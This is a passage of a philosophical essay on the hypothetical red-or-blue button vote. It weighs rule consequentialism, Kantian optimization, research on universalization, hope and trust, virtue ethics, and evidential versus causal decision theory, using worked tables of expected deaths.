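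*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) points out that asking literally what would happen if everyone did the same would make it wrong to become a dentist. It suggests that people instead ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the same. Everyone does feel free to become a dentist, and society survives because few people want to.

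This version still doesn't favour one button over the other for lucid adults. Suppose that 60 per cent of them would press red if they felt free to, and 40 per cent would press blue. The 3.2 billion who press blue then die. A strict rule against either button would have saved them. Freedom to choose can therefore be disastrous, and either rule would be better, but the voters still have to settle on one. They are in much the same position as drivers choosing which side of the road to use. Levine and colleagues regard that choice as a coordination problem, and say that it makes no sense to object to driving on the left by asking what would happen if everyone did.

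### When some people ignore the rule

No rule gets perfect compliance, and Kreuder thinks at least some people would almost certainly press blue. Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences, so they have had to deal with imperfect compliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), George Berkeley was arguably the first rule consequentialist, in 1712.

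Brad Hooker's version, from *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), is the best known today. Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if the overwhelming majority of people, about 90 per cent, accepted it. If the test assumed that everyone would accept the code, there would be no reason to include rules for dealing with people who don't.

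The table compares two simple rules among eight billion voters, assuming that everyone who accepts a rule also follows it.

| Share who follow the rule | What the rest do | Deaths if the rule is "press red" | Deaths if the rule is "press blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | Split evenly | 400 million | 0 |
| 90% | All press red | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Split evenly | 2.4 billion | 0 |
| 40% | All press red | 0 | 3.2 billion |

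If 90 per cent of people comply, the rule "press blue" never does worse than "press red". If the other 10 per cent split evenly, "press red" kills 5 per cent of humanity and "press blue" kills nobody. If the other 10 per cent all press red, both rules save everyone. *Sawtooth Problems* points out that unanimous red has no margin for error, whereas a blue vote of 90 per cent has 3.2 billion presses to spare.

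In the last row, "press blue" is the much worse rule, because its followers are too few to reach a majority and everyone else presses red. "Press blue" therefore tolerates mistakes better only if enough people comply. How many are needed depends on how the people who ignore the rule vote. If they split evenly, even a small group of followers can turn the vote blue, but if they all press red, the followers must be a majority.

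The choice of 90 per cent thus favours blue from the start. Michael Ridge has objected that this figure is arbitrary, and proposes comparing rules by their average results over every level of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent. Let *q* be the share of people ignoring the rule who press blue, and suppose *q* is at most one half. Then the average share of humanity that dies is:

- under "press red": *q*/2
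- under "press blue": (¼ − *q*²) / (2(1 − *q*))

Both rules lead to about a billion deaths when *q* is one quarter. By Ridge's method, "press blue" is the better rule if more than a quarter of the people who ignore it would press blue anyway, and "press red" is better if fewer would. The choice of rule therefore depends on a forecast, much as the choice of a single act does.

Hooker's test also considers how hard it would be to get people to accept a code. It would be hard to persuade 90 per cent of humanity to risk their lives for strangers, whereas most adults would need little persuading to press red. Still, a great deal of teaching would be worthwhile if it saved 400 million lives. A bigger problem for an actual voter is that nobody has done this teaching. Even if "press blue" would be the best rule in a world where 90 per cent of people accepted it, a voter in a world where only 40 per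 cent do may die by following it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this kind of obedience "rule worship".

### Why decide by rules at all

Most consequentialists who judge acts one at a time still advise people to follow rules in daily life. Hooker (2020) gives several reasons in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. People often don't know what their options will lead to, and finding out can take more effort than a better decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and they are biased in their own favour. They would also trust each other less if they knew that everyone else was ready to lie or steal whenever they calculated that it would do more good.

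The effort of calculating hardly matters when half of humanity may die, but bias is a serious worry. A voter who works out the expected deaths must estimate how likely a close vote is, with no data and with their own life at stake. They could easily settle on a forecast that favours red. Someone who enjoys thinking of themselves as a hero could make the opposite mistake.

Familiar moral rules don't remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists rules that such consequentialists typically recommend, including doing good for others generally and paying special attention to family and friends. In the button vote, the rule about doing good could support blue, while the rule about family could support red. A new rule made for the buttons would settle the conflict, but people would need to know that others had adopted it too.

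### Rules that depend on what others will do

An obvious compromise is the rule "press blue if you expect enough others to, and otherwise press red". Under this rule, people join a rescue they expect to succeed and avoid dying in one they expect to fail. But its success depends on people having the same expectations, and it doesn't help them form any. If everyone expects the same result, that result comes about and nobody dies. If 45 per cent of voters expect a blue majority and 55 per cent expect a red one, 3.6 billion people die even though everyone followed the rule.

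David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that adding conditions to rules leads back to judging single acts. Suppose that in some case breaking a rule would do more good than following it. Then adding an exception for cases of that kind would give better results if everyone followed the rule. After enough exceptions, people following the rule would do whatever has the best consequences on each occasion, and asking "What if everyone did that?" would add nothing.

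Lyons holds that a full description of an act includes how many others are doing the same, whenever this affects the result. One person who crosses a newly sown lawn that everyone else avoids is crossing it *when few others do*, and if everyone crossed it only then, the grass would survive. Similarly, a voter who presses red in a lopsided vote is pressing red *when one press can't change the result*, and can accept everyone else doing that too. Once the description includes what others do, the rule becomes to press blue only if one's press is decisive. An impartial person who knew everyone else's choice would also do this.

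But the adjusted rule can do worse than "press blue", because it has the problem that Regan found in theories that apply to each person's act separately. Its followers can all press red, each following the rule correctly, and let people die whom they could have saved together. Lyons's exceptions improve a rule one case at a time, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, whereas a simple rule can change what all its followers do at once.

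Hooker instead replies that a code with endless exceptions would be too hard to learn and would leave people unsure what to expect of each other. The point about learning has little force here, since "press blue unless you expect blue to lose" is easy to remember. The point about trust has more force, because if people know that others will switch to red as soon as they lose confidence, each has to worry about everyone else's confidence. An unconditional rule would remove that worry if people knew most others accepted it. Without that knowledge, someone who follows the rule takes the same risk as any other blue-presser.

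### Kantian reasoning in economics

Economists have turned "What if everybody did that?" into a method for choosing. In *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, Grillo (2026) traces the method to a 1975 paper by Jean-Jacques Laffont about identical people who pay for a public good. If each person decides how much to contribute by assuming everyone will give the same amount, they provide the efficient level of the good without a tax. Economists often call this reasoning Kantian, though Grillo notes that it is closer to rule consequentialism, because people choose based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

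John Roemer developed this idea into a theory of Kantian optimization. In one version, people are in equilibrium when nobody would prefer that everyone multiply their contribution by the same factor. Roemer showed that these equilibria are efficient in a wide range of games, while Nash equilibria often aren't.

The theory applies only to choices that vary continuously, but it can cover the buttons if each voter chooses a probability of pressing blue. Suppose everyone starts at 30 per cent. Any voter would want everyone to double that to 60 per cent, which would almost certainly save everybody, or to cut it to zero, which would save everybody for certain. So 30 per cent is not an equilibrium. Zero is an equilibrium, because multiplying it by any number still gives zero. So is 100 per cent, because everyone already survives and no reduction could improve on that. Roemer's method rules out a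 divided vote but leaves voters to choose between unanimous red and unanimous blue.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe a person who is partly Kantian. In deciding what to do, this person gives some weight to their own actual payoff and the rest to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they did. If the payoff is their own survival, they press red. They would survive if everyone pressed red or if everyone pressed blue, so the Kantian part of the calculation favors neither button, and red is safer in the actual vote.

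Adding concern for others can reverse this when toddlers vote. In the earlier example, universal blue saves 200 million more children than universal red. If an impartial voter counts those lives in the imagined result, a weight of just over one in 200 million on that result is enough to favour blue, even if the voter is certain that blue will lose and that they will die. This seems to justify a useless death far too easily. The voter is counting millions of imaginary rescues against one real death, and anyone who accepts this method needs a reason to count them on the same scale.

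Treating people alike is also harder when their circumstances differ. In one of Grillo's examples, two people with incomes of 1 and 3 share a public good, and each gets a payoff equal to the size of the good multiplied by the money they keep. If both act selfishly, only the richer person contributes, and the poorer person gets a payoff of 1.5. If both give half their income, the poorer person gets only 1. Grillo suggests counting acts as alike when they give everyone equal gains over the selfish result.

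That standard suits cooperation for mutual benefit, but lucid adults who would all press red gain nothing by moving to blue. If toddlers vote too, only the toddlers benefit from the move. A binding agreement to press blue still wouldn't harm the adults, since everyone would survive, but voters alone in private rooms can't make one.

### How people use the question

Levine and colleagues studied whether people judge acts by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do them. They used threshold problems, such as overfishing, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their first study, 150 people read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and said which explanations of why the act was wrong convinced them. For threshold problems, 77 per cent of responses endorsed the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, while 20 per cent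 endorsed the explanation that the act harmed someone.

The next experiment tested the reasoning more directly. Twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and one of them, John, wants to use a powerful new hook. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. In one version, none of the other 19 wants the hook. In the other, all 19 want it but have decided not to use it, to protect the fish. John knows in both versions that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it will do no harm. Even so, 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when nobody else wanted it, but only 44 per cent when everybody else did.

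Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that there was a rule against the hook. To check this, Levine and colleagues kept the restraint the same and varied whether widespread use would harm the fish. John's choice was acceptable to 93 per cent of participants when there was no danger to the fish, and to 51 per cent when there was. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out. Judgments still varied with the number of people who would want to do the same, so participants were thinking of the others' losses as well as his.

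Many participants did not reason this way. When Levine and colleagues asked each person about several numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent always found John's act acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers with the numbers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to die. Children aged four to eleven showed the same tendency in a simpler experiment, though about 79 per cent of those who judged two stories gave the same answer to both.

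Later studies have found similar reasoning in other settings. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed people animated figures queuing for water and asked whether it was all right for one to leave the line. They proposed that people combine the likely harm with what would happen if everyone felt free to ignore the queue. Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) describes *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), in which participants imagined people cutting the line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Their answers about what would happen if people could always cut the line that way predicted whether they thought it unacceptable better than their answers to any other question. *How universal is universalization?* used a video game with 2,652 people in 20 countries and found such reasoning in every country, though its strength varied.

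There is also evidence that people combine this reasoning with concern for others. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a paper about bargaining, cites work by van Leeuwen and Alger in which a model that included both explained behaviour better than a model with only one.

It is hard to predict from the fishing experiments how people would judge pressing red, because the two cases differ. If everyone uses the hook, the fish die, but if everyone presses red, nobody dies. John would also lose only some extra fish by not using the hook, while someone who doesn't press red may die. A participant who thinks John shouldn't use the hook could consistently think it acceptable for a stranger to press red.

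The popularity of this reasoning also doesn't show that it is correct. Levine and colleagues suggest that it helps people find, without negotiating, rules they could all agree on. That would explain why it is useful at the lake, where everyone loses if the fish die out. A defender of blue would still have to explain why someone should risk their life to follow a rule that others could have agreed on but haven't.

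## Hope, trust and character as reasons to cooperate

Many people give a simpler reason for pressing blue than a rule. They say that blue is the only realistic way to save everyone, and they hope others will see this too. They are right about blue if toddlers vote, but each person controls only one press and still needs a reason to risk death before knowing what the others will do.

### Hoping, expecting and acting

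The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes a standard account on which hoping for something means wanting it and believing that it is possible but not certain. Almost no philosophers also require a minimum probability. A voter who thinks a blue majority has a one in a hundred chance can therefore hope for one, whereas an optimist would think it likely.

Someone can hope in this sense that everyone lives and still press red, so the hope is not by itself a reason to choose either button. A red-presser whose sister has pressed blue wants blue to win as much as anyone does. They might pay for a worldwide campaign for blue if they thought it would succeed, and still press red when all they control is one vote.

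The philosopher Luc Bovens adds that people who hope also picture what they hope for. He thinks this makes hope valuable even when it can't affect the result. The picturing is pleasant and helps people understand themselves, and dwelling on another person's well-being is part of loving them. A voter who spends the night before the vote imagining all eight billion people alive the next day may get these benefits, but they come from hoping and don't depend on which button the voter presses.

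### Acting as if blue will win

Pettit (2004) argues in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* that the standard account covers only superficial hope. Substantial hope means acting as if the desired outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, whatever one believes about the odds. Pettit compares it to precaution. People who hire a builder for $100,000 are often told to plan as if the bill will be $110,000, even if they don't believe it will be. Doing so protects them from an overrun and saves them from changing their plans with every piece of news.

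Pettit thinks hope protects people from losing heart. Many find a 10 per cent chance of success so depressing that they stop trying properly, which makes the chance even smaller. If they act as if success were a good prospect, they keep the full 10 per cent chance. Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because they can openly admit what they are doing.

That is a good argument for someone with a serious illness or a long and difficult project, because discouragement reduces their effort and their effort affects the result. Pressing a button takes no stamina, and a blue press counts the same whether or not the voter is hopeful. Hope could at most stop a voter from losing their nerve at the last moment, which helps only if they already had good reason to press blue.

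The comparison with precaution also raises a problem here, because the voter both hopes for a blue majority and fears a red one. Acting from hope means acting as if blue will win, while acting from precaution means acting as if red will. Since Pettit's reasons for adopting either assumption are practical, the voter has to compare the danger of losing heart with the danger of being unprotected. Being unprotected is much more serious in a vote that takes a second and may kill them.

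Suppose a voter expects 40 per cent of the vote to be blue, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Pressing blue then saves about half a life in expectation and carries a 98 per cent risk of death. If the voter acts as if the forecast were 60 per cent, the expected saving is the same, because both forecasts are equally far from the threshold, but the assumed risk drops to about 2 per cent. The hopeful assumption makes blue look attractive only because it understates the risk of death, which is still 98 per cent.

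Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people usually regard the odds as good enough to try, rather than acting as if the odds were better than they are. On her account, a hopeful person takes the probability from the evidence, judges that it permits hopeful activities, and treats the outcome's appeal as a reason to engage in them. A review of her book *How We Hope* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that a hopeful person who overrates the probability is irrational, but that judging the odds good enough is a practical matter. Two voters can therefore both expect 40 per cent blue and press different buttons without either misreading the evidence.

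This describes many blue-pressers better than Pettit's account does, but it gives them less support. Martin holds that hope is rational as long as its activities, which include daydreaming and looking forward as well as acting, serve the person's rational ends. A voter can therefore have good reason to daydream about a blue victory without having good reason to bet their life on it. Whether a 98 per cent risk is worth taking still depends on how much they value their own life and other people's. Rioux's *Hope as a Source of Grit* describes the hope of people who persevere as involving a "risk-inclined" weighting of competing concerns. A blue-presser could similarly admit to giving the best outcome extra weight. That may be a reasonable attitude to risk, but nobody has a duty to share it.

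### The passengers on the train

In *The Will to Believe*, William James gives an example of a belief that can become true because people hold it. A few robbers can loot a whole train of individually brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, whereas each passenger fears that if he resists, they will shoot him before anyone backs him up. If the passengers believed that the whole carriage would rise at once, each of them would rise, and nobody would attempt to rob trains. James calls this trust "precursive faith" and thinks that armies, ships and athletic teams all depend on it. He argues that when faith in a fact can help create the fact, it is absurd to condemn people for believing before they have enough evidence.

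The passengers are in a threshold game, since a lone resister dies and a large enough group wins. They have more to gain from resisting than lucid adults have from pressing blue, because the passengers lose their money if everyone stays seated, while nobody dies if everyone presses red. Still, James's point about trust also holds for the button. If billions of adults pressed blue, it would be largely because they trusted one another to do it.

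But the train is safe only if most of the passengers have this faith. If one passenger acquires it while the rest stay afraid, he gets up and the robbers shoot him. His faith can help make the train safe only if the others see him rise and take courage. James's example of friendship also depends on other people responding. A man who shows that he expects people to like him often wins them over because of how he treats them. In the button vote, everyone is alone in a room and nobody learns what anyone else pressed until it is too late to respond, so one voter's faith adds only their own press.

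James also asks what proof there is that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". He was defending religious belief, and saw no proof in that case. For a single voter choosing between the buttons, there is something close to proof. A voter who wrongly hopes that blue will win presses blue and dies, while one who wrongly fears that red will win presses red and usually harms nobody. The exception is when the other votes are tied, because the red vote then kills four billion people. For humanity as a whole, fear can easily be the worse mistake, because a widespread, groundless expectation that red will win can make it win.

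James claims a right to choose his own form of risk, and asks people not to veto each other's choices. His argument fairly defends someone who presses blue out of hope against the charge of irrationality, but it leaves everyone else free to decline the risk.

### When hope can spread

A person's hope can change what others do if they can see it. Pettit describes how members of a group "make a ceremony" of agreeing that each will act as if the others will do their part and the joint effort will succeed. Each member then knows that the others are acting on the same hope. Groups break up when members drop this assumption or suspect that the others have.

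If humanity had a week to talk before the vote, public pledges to press blue could serve as such a ceremony. Nobody could check whether people kept their pledges, because the vote is private. Like any campaign for blue, the pledges could also leave blue just short of a majority, so anyone who spreads hope risks other people's lives as well as their own.

A practice round would be safer. Everyone would vote once with no deaths and see the total before the real vote. Pressing blue in the practice round would carry no risk and would slightly raise other people's expectations of how many will press blue. Even a very cautious person would have reason to do it in the hope of encouraging others, and would then have better evidence for deciding how to vote in the real round. Over several practice rounds, trust could build in the way James describes. The final vote would still be private and deadly,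 but people would have some grounds for hope.

### Hope against despair

Immanuel Kant worried about good people who see no result from what they do. Chignell, in *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, applies this worry to shoppers who boycott factory-farmed chicken. The supply chain is so large that one shopper's boycott almost certainly changes nothing. One of his shoppers, Oppy, judges acts only by their effects and concludes that he may as well buy the chicken. Another, Hope, thinks the purchase is wrong for other reasons, but the thought that her boycott achieves nothing discourages her and gradually weakens her resolve, a condition Chignell calls despair.

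Kant's example was a righteous atheist, someone like the philosopher Spinoza, who is honest and kind but sees deceit and violence all around, and good people dying as wretchedly as bad ones. Kant thought that such a person could not keep up the effort without trusting that God would see justice done. Chignell looks for a version without God. In outline, the argument is:

1. A person ought to do a certain act.
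2. Without hope that it will make a difference, they will become discouraged.
3. If they become discouraged, they will almost certainly stop doing it.
4. So they have a moral reason to keep that hope alive.

According to Chignell's theory of hope, two people can want the same thing and think it equally likely, yet one hopes while the other despairs, because one focuses on the fact that it could happen and the other on how unlikely it is. A person can therefore try to hope by directing their attention to the possibility. But they can't reasonably persuade themselves of something the evidence rules out. Unless they are a dictator, a celebrity or a top-level influencer, for example, they can't reasonably think that their lunch order will cause thousands of strangers to give up chicken.

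A blue-presser could try to dwell on the chance of casting the decisive vote. Chignell admits that this gets harder as the chance shrinks, and here it is only one in four billion. He also considers the hope that one's own choice is a sign of what many others will choose. That hope would help the blue-presser more if it were well founded.

The bigger obstacle is step 1. The discouraged shopper already has grounds for her boycott, and hope only helps her stick to it. If some other argument shows that people have a duty to press blue, a frightened voter has a moral reason to stay hopeful. Otherwise, losing the resolve to press blue is no moral failure, and it may save the voter's life. Steady hope is also most useful when someone has to resist the same small temptation repeatedly, as the shopper does, whereas the voter makes a single decision that may kill them.

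### Becoming a cooperative person

Hope and trust are much better reasons for living in a certain way than for pressing a certain button. People who expect help from each other can do things together that suspicious people can't, and those who keep showing trust often get it back. If upbringing and good institutions raised the share of people who press blue from 40 to 60 per cent, they would save 3.2 billion lives. Parents and teachers would have had an excellent reason to encourage trust long before the vote.

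Someone with that upbringing will probably press blue, but they aren't necessarily right to do so in every vote. A habit of stopping for strangers whose cars have broken down makes a town better, even if one driver who stops gets robbed. Pressing blue in private also doesn't help build the habit in others, since nobody knows who pressed it if blue wins. If blue loses, the person who pressed it dies, and society loses someone it needs for cooperation.

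Blöser and Stahl (2017) argue in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity* that some hopes are rational because they help make a person who they are, whether or not they help the person achieve anything. A woman who has built her life on faith in other people may feel that pressing red would mean giving up that life, even if it kept her alive. This reason doesn't depend on the odds, and it could matter a great deal to her. But a man who has built his life around his children can have an equally deep reason to press red and go home to them.

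### Callous, cynical or foolhardy

Kreuder considers the buttons using virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they show. Pressing red may show callousness toward other people's lives, or cynicism if the voter presses it because they don't trust the majority to choose blue. Kreuder's reply on behalf of red uses Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. It would be cowardly to do nothing while a thief takes an old woman's purse, but reckless to charge the thief if he pulls out a gun. Blue-pressers may likewise be foolhardy, because they risk their lives to improve other people's chances only slightly.

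The charges of callousness and cynicism don't fit every red-presser. An altruist who accepts the no-difference argument isn't callous, and distrust is cynical only if it goes beyond the evidence. A voter isn't cynical for expecting 35 per cent blue on good grounds, but may be if they assume the worst about others to excuse themselves from taking a risk.

Whether voting blue is foolhardy also depends on the share of blue votes the voter expects. A voter who thinks any blue share from 25 to 75 per cent equally likely would save one life on average by voting blue, at a 50 per cent risk of dying. Many people would call a swimmer brave for accepting those odds to save a drowning stranger. But voting blue is foolhardy by nearly any standard for a voter who expects 35 per cent blue, with a standard deviation of 5 points, because that voter would almost certainly die and would save less than a twentieth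 of a life on average.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought that cowards despair and that brave people are hopeful, but that hopeful people are not always brave. He didn't consider people brave if they felt confident only because they had been lucky before, or if they stayed hopeful in a storm at sea, where they had no chance to show prowess and death wasn't noble. Someone who presses blue and feels safe because blue won every online poll resembles the people who trust their luck. They may be very kind, but they hardly believe they are in danger, so their choice is little evidence of whether they are brave. Pressing a button doesn't show prowess either, though dying in an attempt to save strangers could well be noble.

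People with very different characters can thus press the same button, and an observer who knows only the colour can't tell which character led to the choice. Kreuder also allows that pressing blue may be admirable without being a duty. Whether it is a duty depends on how much risk a duty can require someone to take.

### Expressing a value

Some people press blue to take a stand. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky gave an influential account of similar reasons for voting. They argued that because one ballot almost never decides an election, people vote to express support rather than to choose a government, much as football fans cheer without expecting to change the score. On this account, voting isn't pointless just because a tie is very unlikely.

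Chignell (2020) notes that a vote for a president can signal support even when it doesn't affect who wins, whereas an unsold chicken sandwich just adds to the surplus. A blue press is like the vote, since it adds to a total that the world might see. But it is one press among billions, so it signals support mostly to the person who makes it. Chignell also mentions the symbolic value of "standing with the good", which needs no audience. This value depends on some agreement about which choice is good, and red-pressers can reply that blue stands for needless danger.

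Cheering also carries no risk, and neither does pressing blue in an online poll. When the deaths are real, the value of the gesture has to outweigh the danger. Suppose someone would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to make the gesture. If they expect 60 per cent of people to press blue, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the risk is about one in 2,300, more than 400 times what they would accept. If red has an even chance of winning, the risk is 500,000 times what they would accept.

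### Not wanting to live where red won

Some blue-pressers would rather die than live in a world where red had won. According to Kreuder, they argue that the considerate people would be dead and the survivors would be calculating people who put themselves first.

This is a consistent preference about one's own life. If surviving a red victory is worth nothing to a voter, their self-weight in that case is zero, and even the smallest chance of a tie favours blue. But probably few people have this preference on reflection. If someone voted last, knowing that red was already a billion votes ahead, pressing blue would only kill them. Anyone who would press red then wants to live even in the world they dread. They strongly want blue to win, but one press does little to bring that about.

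The picture of the survivors is also too bleak. If 45 per cent of people pressed blue, 4.4 billion would survive, including toddlers who happened to press red, parents who wanted to come home, and people who would have pressed blue if they had expected a blue majority. They would all know that everyone still alive had pressed red, which could badly damage trust. But a world with so many orphans would need considerate people, and those who pressed blue in a losing vote would not be there to help. If red is going to win anyway, the prospect of a harsh world gives a considerate person a reason to survive.

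### Weighing a gesture against a life

Reasons of character and expression can enter the earlier calculation as an extra benefit of pressing blue. Let *v* be that benefit, measured in strangers' lives. Pressing blue is then better when

*f*(½)/2 + *v* > *w* × (chance that red wins)

Take a voter who counts their own life as equal to five strangers' lives.

| Belief about the blue share | Expected others saved | Weighted risk to the voter | Blue is better if *v* is above |
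|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 0.60, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Anything from 0.25 to 0.75, equally likely | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Bell curve around 0.40, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.54 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

In the first row, the voter should press blue even if the gesture is worth nothing to them, but in the other two the gesture has to be worth more to them than a stranger's life. Suppose the result were already certain, and someone offered to save one stranger if the voter pressed red. A voter with a *v* of 1.5 would refuse and let the stranger die, which would be strange if the gesture is meant to express concern for strangers. Smaller values of *v* can still decide the choice for voters who are nearly indifferent. With the belief in the middle row, a voter with a self-weight of 2.1 needs a *v* of only 0.05.

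A blue-presser could answer that people may sacrifice their own lives for a gesture but not anyone else's. Many people think this way and admire those who die rather than renounce their faith. On that view, *v* can be large when voters weigh it against their own death and small when they weigh it against a stranger's. This would justify the blue-presser in taking the risk but give them little justification for telling anyone else to take it.

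## Treating one's choice as evidence of what others choose

A blue-presser can also deny that only one press is at stake. People who reason similarly often make the same choice, so a voter who chooses blue has some evidence that many others are choosing it too. If those presses count together, the chance that they decide the vote may not be tiny, in which case step 1 of the no-difference argument fails.

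### Two robots in separate cells

The blogger transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *One David Lewis defects on another*, imagines a prisoner's dilemma between two identical robots that reason exactly the same way about such choices. Suppose each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, it goes free and the other gets ten years.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would lead the agent to expect the best outcome. A robot that stays silent can be sure that its twin has stayed silent too, so it expects one year. If it confesses, it expects five, so by this theory it should stay silent.

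In causal decision theory, only the effects of an act matter. The robots sit in separate cells, so neither can influence the other. Confessing shortens a robot's sentence by one year if its twin stays silent and by five years if its twin confesses. Under this theory, the robot should therefore confess, although two robots that reason this way each serve five years instead of the one year they would serve if both stayed silent.

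The philosopher David Lewis defended the causal answer, which is to confess, for a prisoner whose opponent is a replica. The blogger transhumanist_atom_understander imagines a robot built to reason like Lewis. It would say that its twin was going to confess regardless, so staying silent would only have lengthened its own sentence. The blogger thinks that if one robot had stayed silent, the other would have too. This argument for silence doesn't depend on kindness, so it applies even if the robots are enemies, each willing to serve an extra month to keep the other locked up for a year.

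The earlier calculation of expected deaths was causal, because it held everyone else's choices fixed and estimated the effect of one more press. An evidential voter instead compares the result they should expect after pressing blue with what they should expect after pressing red.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the cooperative answer "superrational" in *Scientific American* in 1983. Superrational people know that they are all equally good reasoners facing the same problem, so each can infer that the others will reach the same conclusion. Only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing remain possible, and each person picks the best of these. A superrational person expects everyone to make the same choice, while a Kantian asks only what would happen if they did.

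Hofstadter tried this on 20 friends, each of whom chose once whether to cooperate or defect with all the others. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned 57 dollars. Instead, 14 defected and earned 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated earned 15 dollars each. Even people he had picked partly for their intelligence didn't all reach the same conclusion.

If all eight billion voters are superrational, superrationality favours neither button, because each voter expects everyone else to press the same button they do, and nobody dies in either case. The similarity between voters supports pressing blue only if there are also people who press blue for their own reasons and need saving.

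Similarity between agents can even count against making a sacrifice. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay a dollar to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets a million dollars, but volunteers get nothing. Since the agents all choose alike, they either all lose a dollar or all stay where they are, so none should volunteer. They need one agent to act differently from the rest. Blue-pressers don't have that problem, because a blue majority of any size saves everyone, including its own members.

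### One press as a sample of humanity

Most voters are only partly alike, so one person's choice is weak evidence of what the others will choose. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

A voter might start from the Jeffreys prior, a probability curve over possible blue shares that peaks near 0 and 1, and treat their own press as if it came from a person picked at random. After pressing blue, the voter multiplies the curve's height at each blue share by that share, then rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1 again. After pressing red, they multiply by the red share instead. High blue shares become more likely after a blue press and less likely after a red one.

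| | After pressing blue | After pressing red |
|---|---|---|
| Expected blue share | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that red wins | 18% | 82% |
| Average blue share if red wins | 31% | 15% |
| Expected deaths among eight billion others | about 450 million | 1 billion |

If the voter presses blue, the chance that red wins is exactly ½ − 1/π. When red does win, more people die on average if the voter pressed blue, because the blue share was probably higher. But red wins so much less often after a blue press that expected deaths are still about 546 million lower than if the voter pressed red.

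On the causal calculation, pressing blue with this starting belief saves only about a third of a life on average. Evidential reasoning turns that into 546 million lives. It also makes the size of the group matter. The expected number of deaths falls by about 6.8 per cent of *N*, while the voter's own risk stays at 18 per cent, so blue is better when

0.068 × *N* > 0.18 × *w*

or when *N* is more than about 2.7 times *w*. Someone who counts their own life as equal to 100 strangers' lives should press blue in any group of more than about 270. In a vote of eight billion, only a person with a *w* above three billion should press red.

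### The assumption that drives the result

No one is a perfectly random sample of humanity, but with billions of people voting, even a very weak correlation between one voter's choice and everyone else's outweighs most people's concern for themselves. Suppose the voter thinks there is only one chance in a million that their choice is a fair sample, and that otherwise it is no evidence of what anyone else chooses. Pressing blue still goes with about 546 fewer expected deaths, against a risk to the voter of about 50 per cent.

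The starting belief matters more, because it can reverse the result. The next table changes only that belief and keeps the assumption that one's own press is a fair sample.

| Belief before pressing | Expected deaths among the others after pressing blue, compared with red |
|---|---|
| Peaks near 0 and 1 (the Jeffreys prior) | 546 million fewer |
| Anything from 25% to 75% blue, equally likely | 667 million fewer |
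| Bell curve around 60%, standard deviation 3 points | 760,000 fewer |
| Bell curve around 40%, standard deviation 10 points | 123 million fewer |
| Bell curve around 40%, standard deviation 5 points | 36 million more |
| Bell curve around 40%, standard deviation 3 points | 29 million more |

Pressing blue is always evidence of a higher blue share. But in the last two rows, the extra blue votes mostly come in elections that blue loses anyway, where each one is an extra death. An evidential voter with one of these forecasts should press red for others' sake as well as their own.

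The Jeffreys prior is also so vague that a single press moves the expected blue share to either 25 or 75 per cent. If the voter's belief were as firm as one based on a random poll of 1,000 people, the expected shares after pressing blue and after pressing red would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. That is still eight million people, but the forecast again determines whether they would help to save the other blue voters or die with them. The Jeffreys prior therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, since few voters could honestly claim to know so little about other people.

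### Voters who move together

A simpler model does not use Bayes' theorem. Let *B* be the share of people who will press blue whatever the voter does, and *C* the share, including the voter, who will choose as the voter does. Everyone else will press red.

| *B* | *C* | Deaths if the voter presses red | Deaths if the voter presses blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 30% | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
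| 55% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the voter and those who choose the same way bring blue to 55 per cent and save the 30 per cent, or 2.4 billion people. In the second, they bring blue to only 40 per cent, and 800 million more people die. The correlation that makes a voter's choice matter more therefore also increases the number of deaths a mistake can cause.

A voter who doesn't know *C* has to weigh the two cases. With *B* at 30 per cent, and *C* equal to either 25 or 10 per cent, an impartial voter should press blue if the chance of the larger figure is above one in four, because success saves three times as many people as failure kills. Suppose instead that only 5 per cent press blue independently, and that *C* is either 50 or 40 per cent. Success saves 5 per cent of humanity and failure kills 40 per cent, so the chance of success has to be above 89 per cent. The same calculation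 applies to Regan's willing cooperators, but the people in *C* need only press the same button, whether or not they intend to cooperate with anybody.

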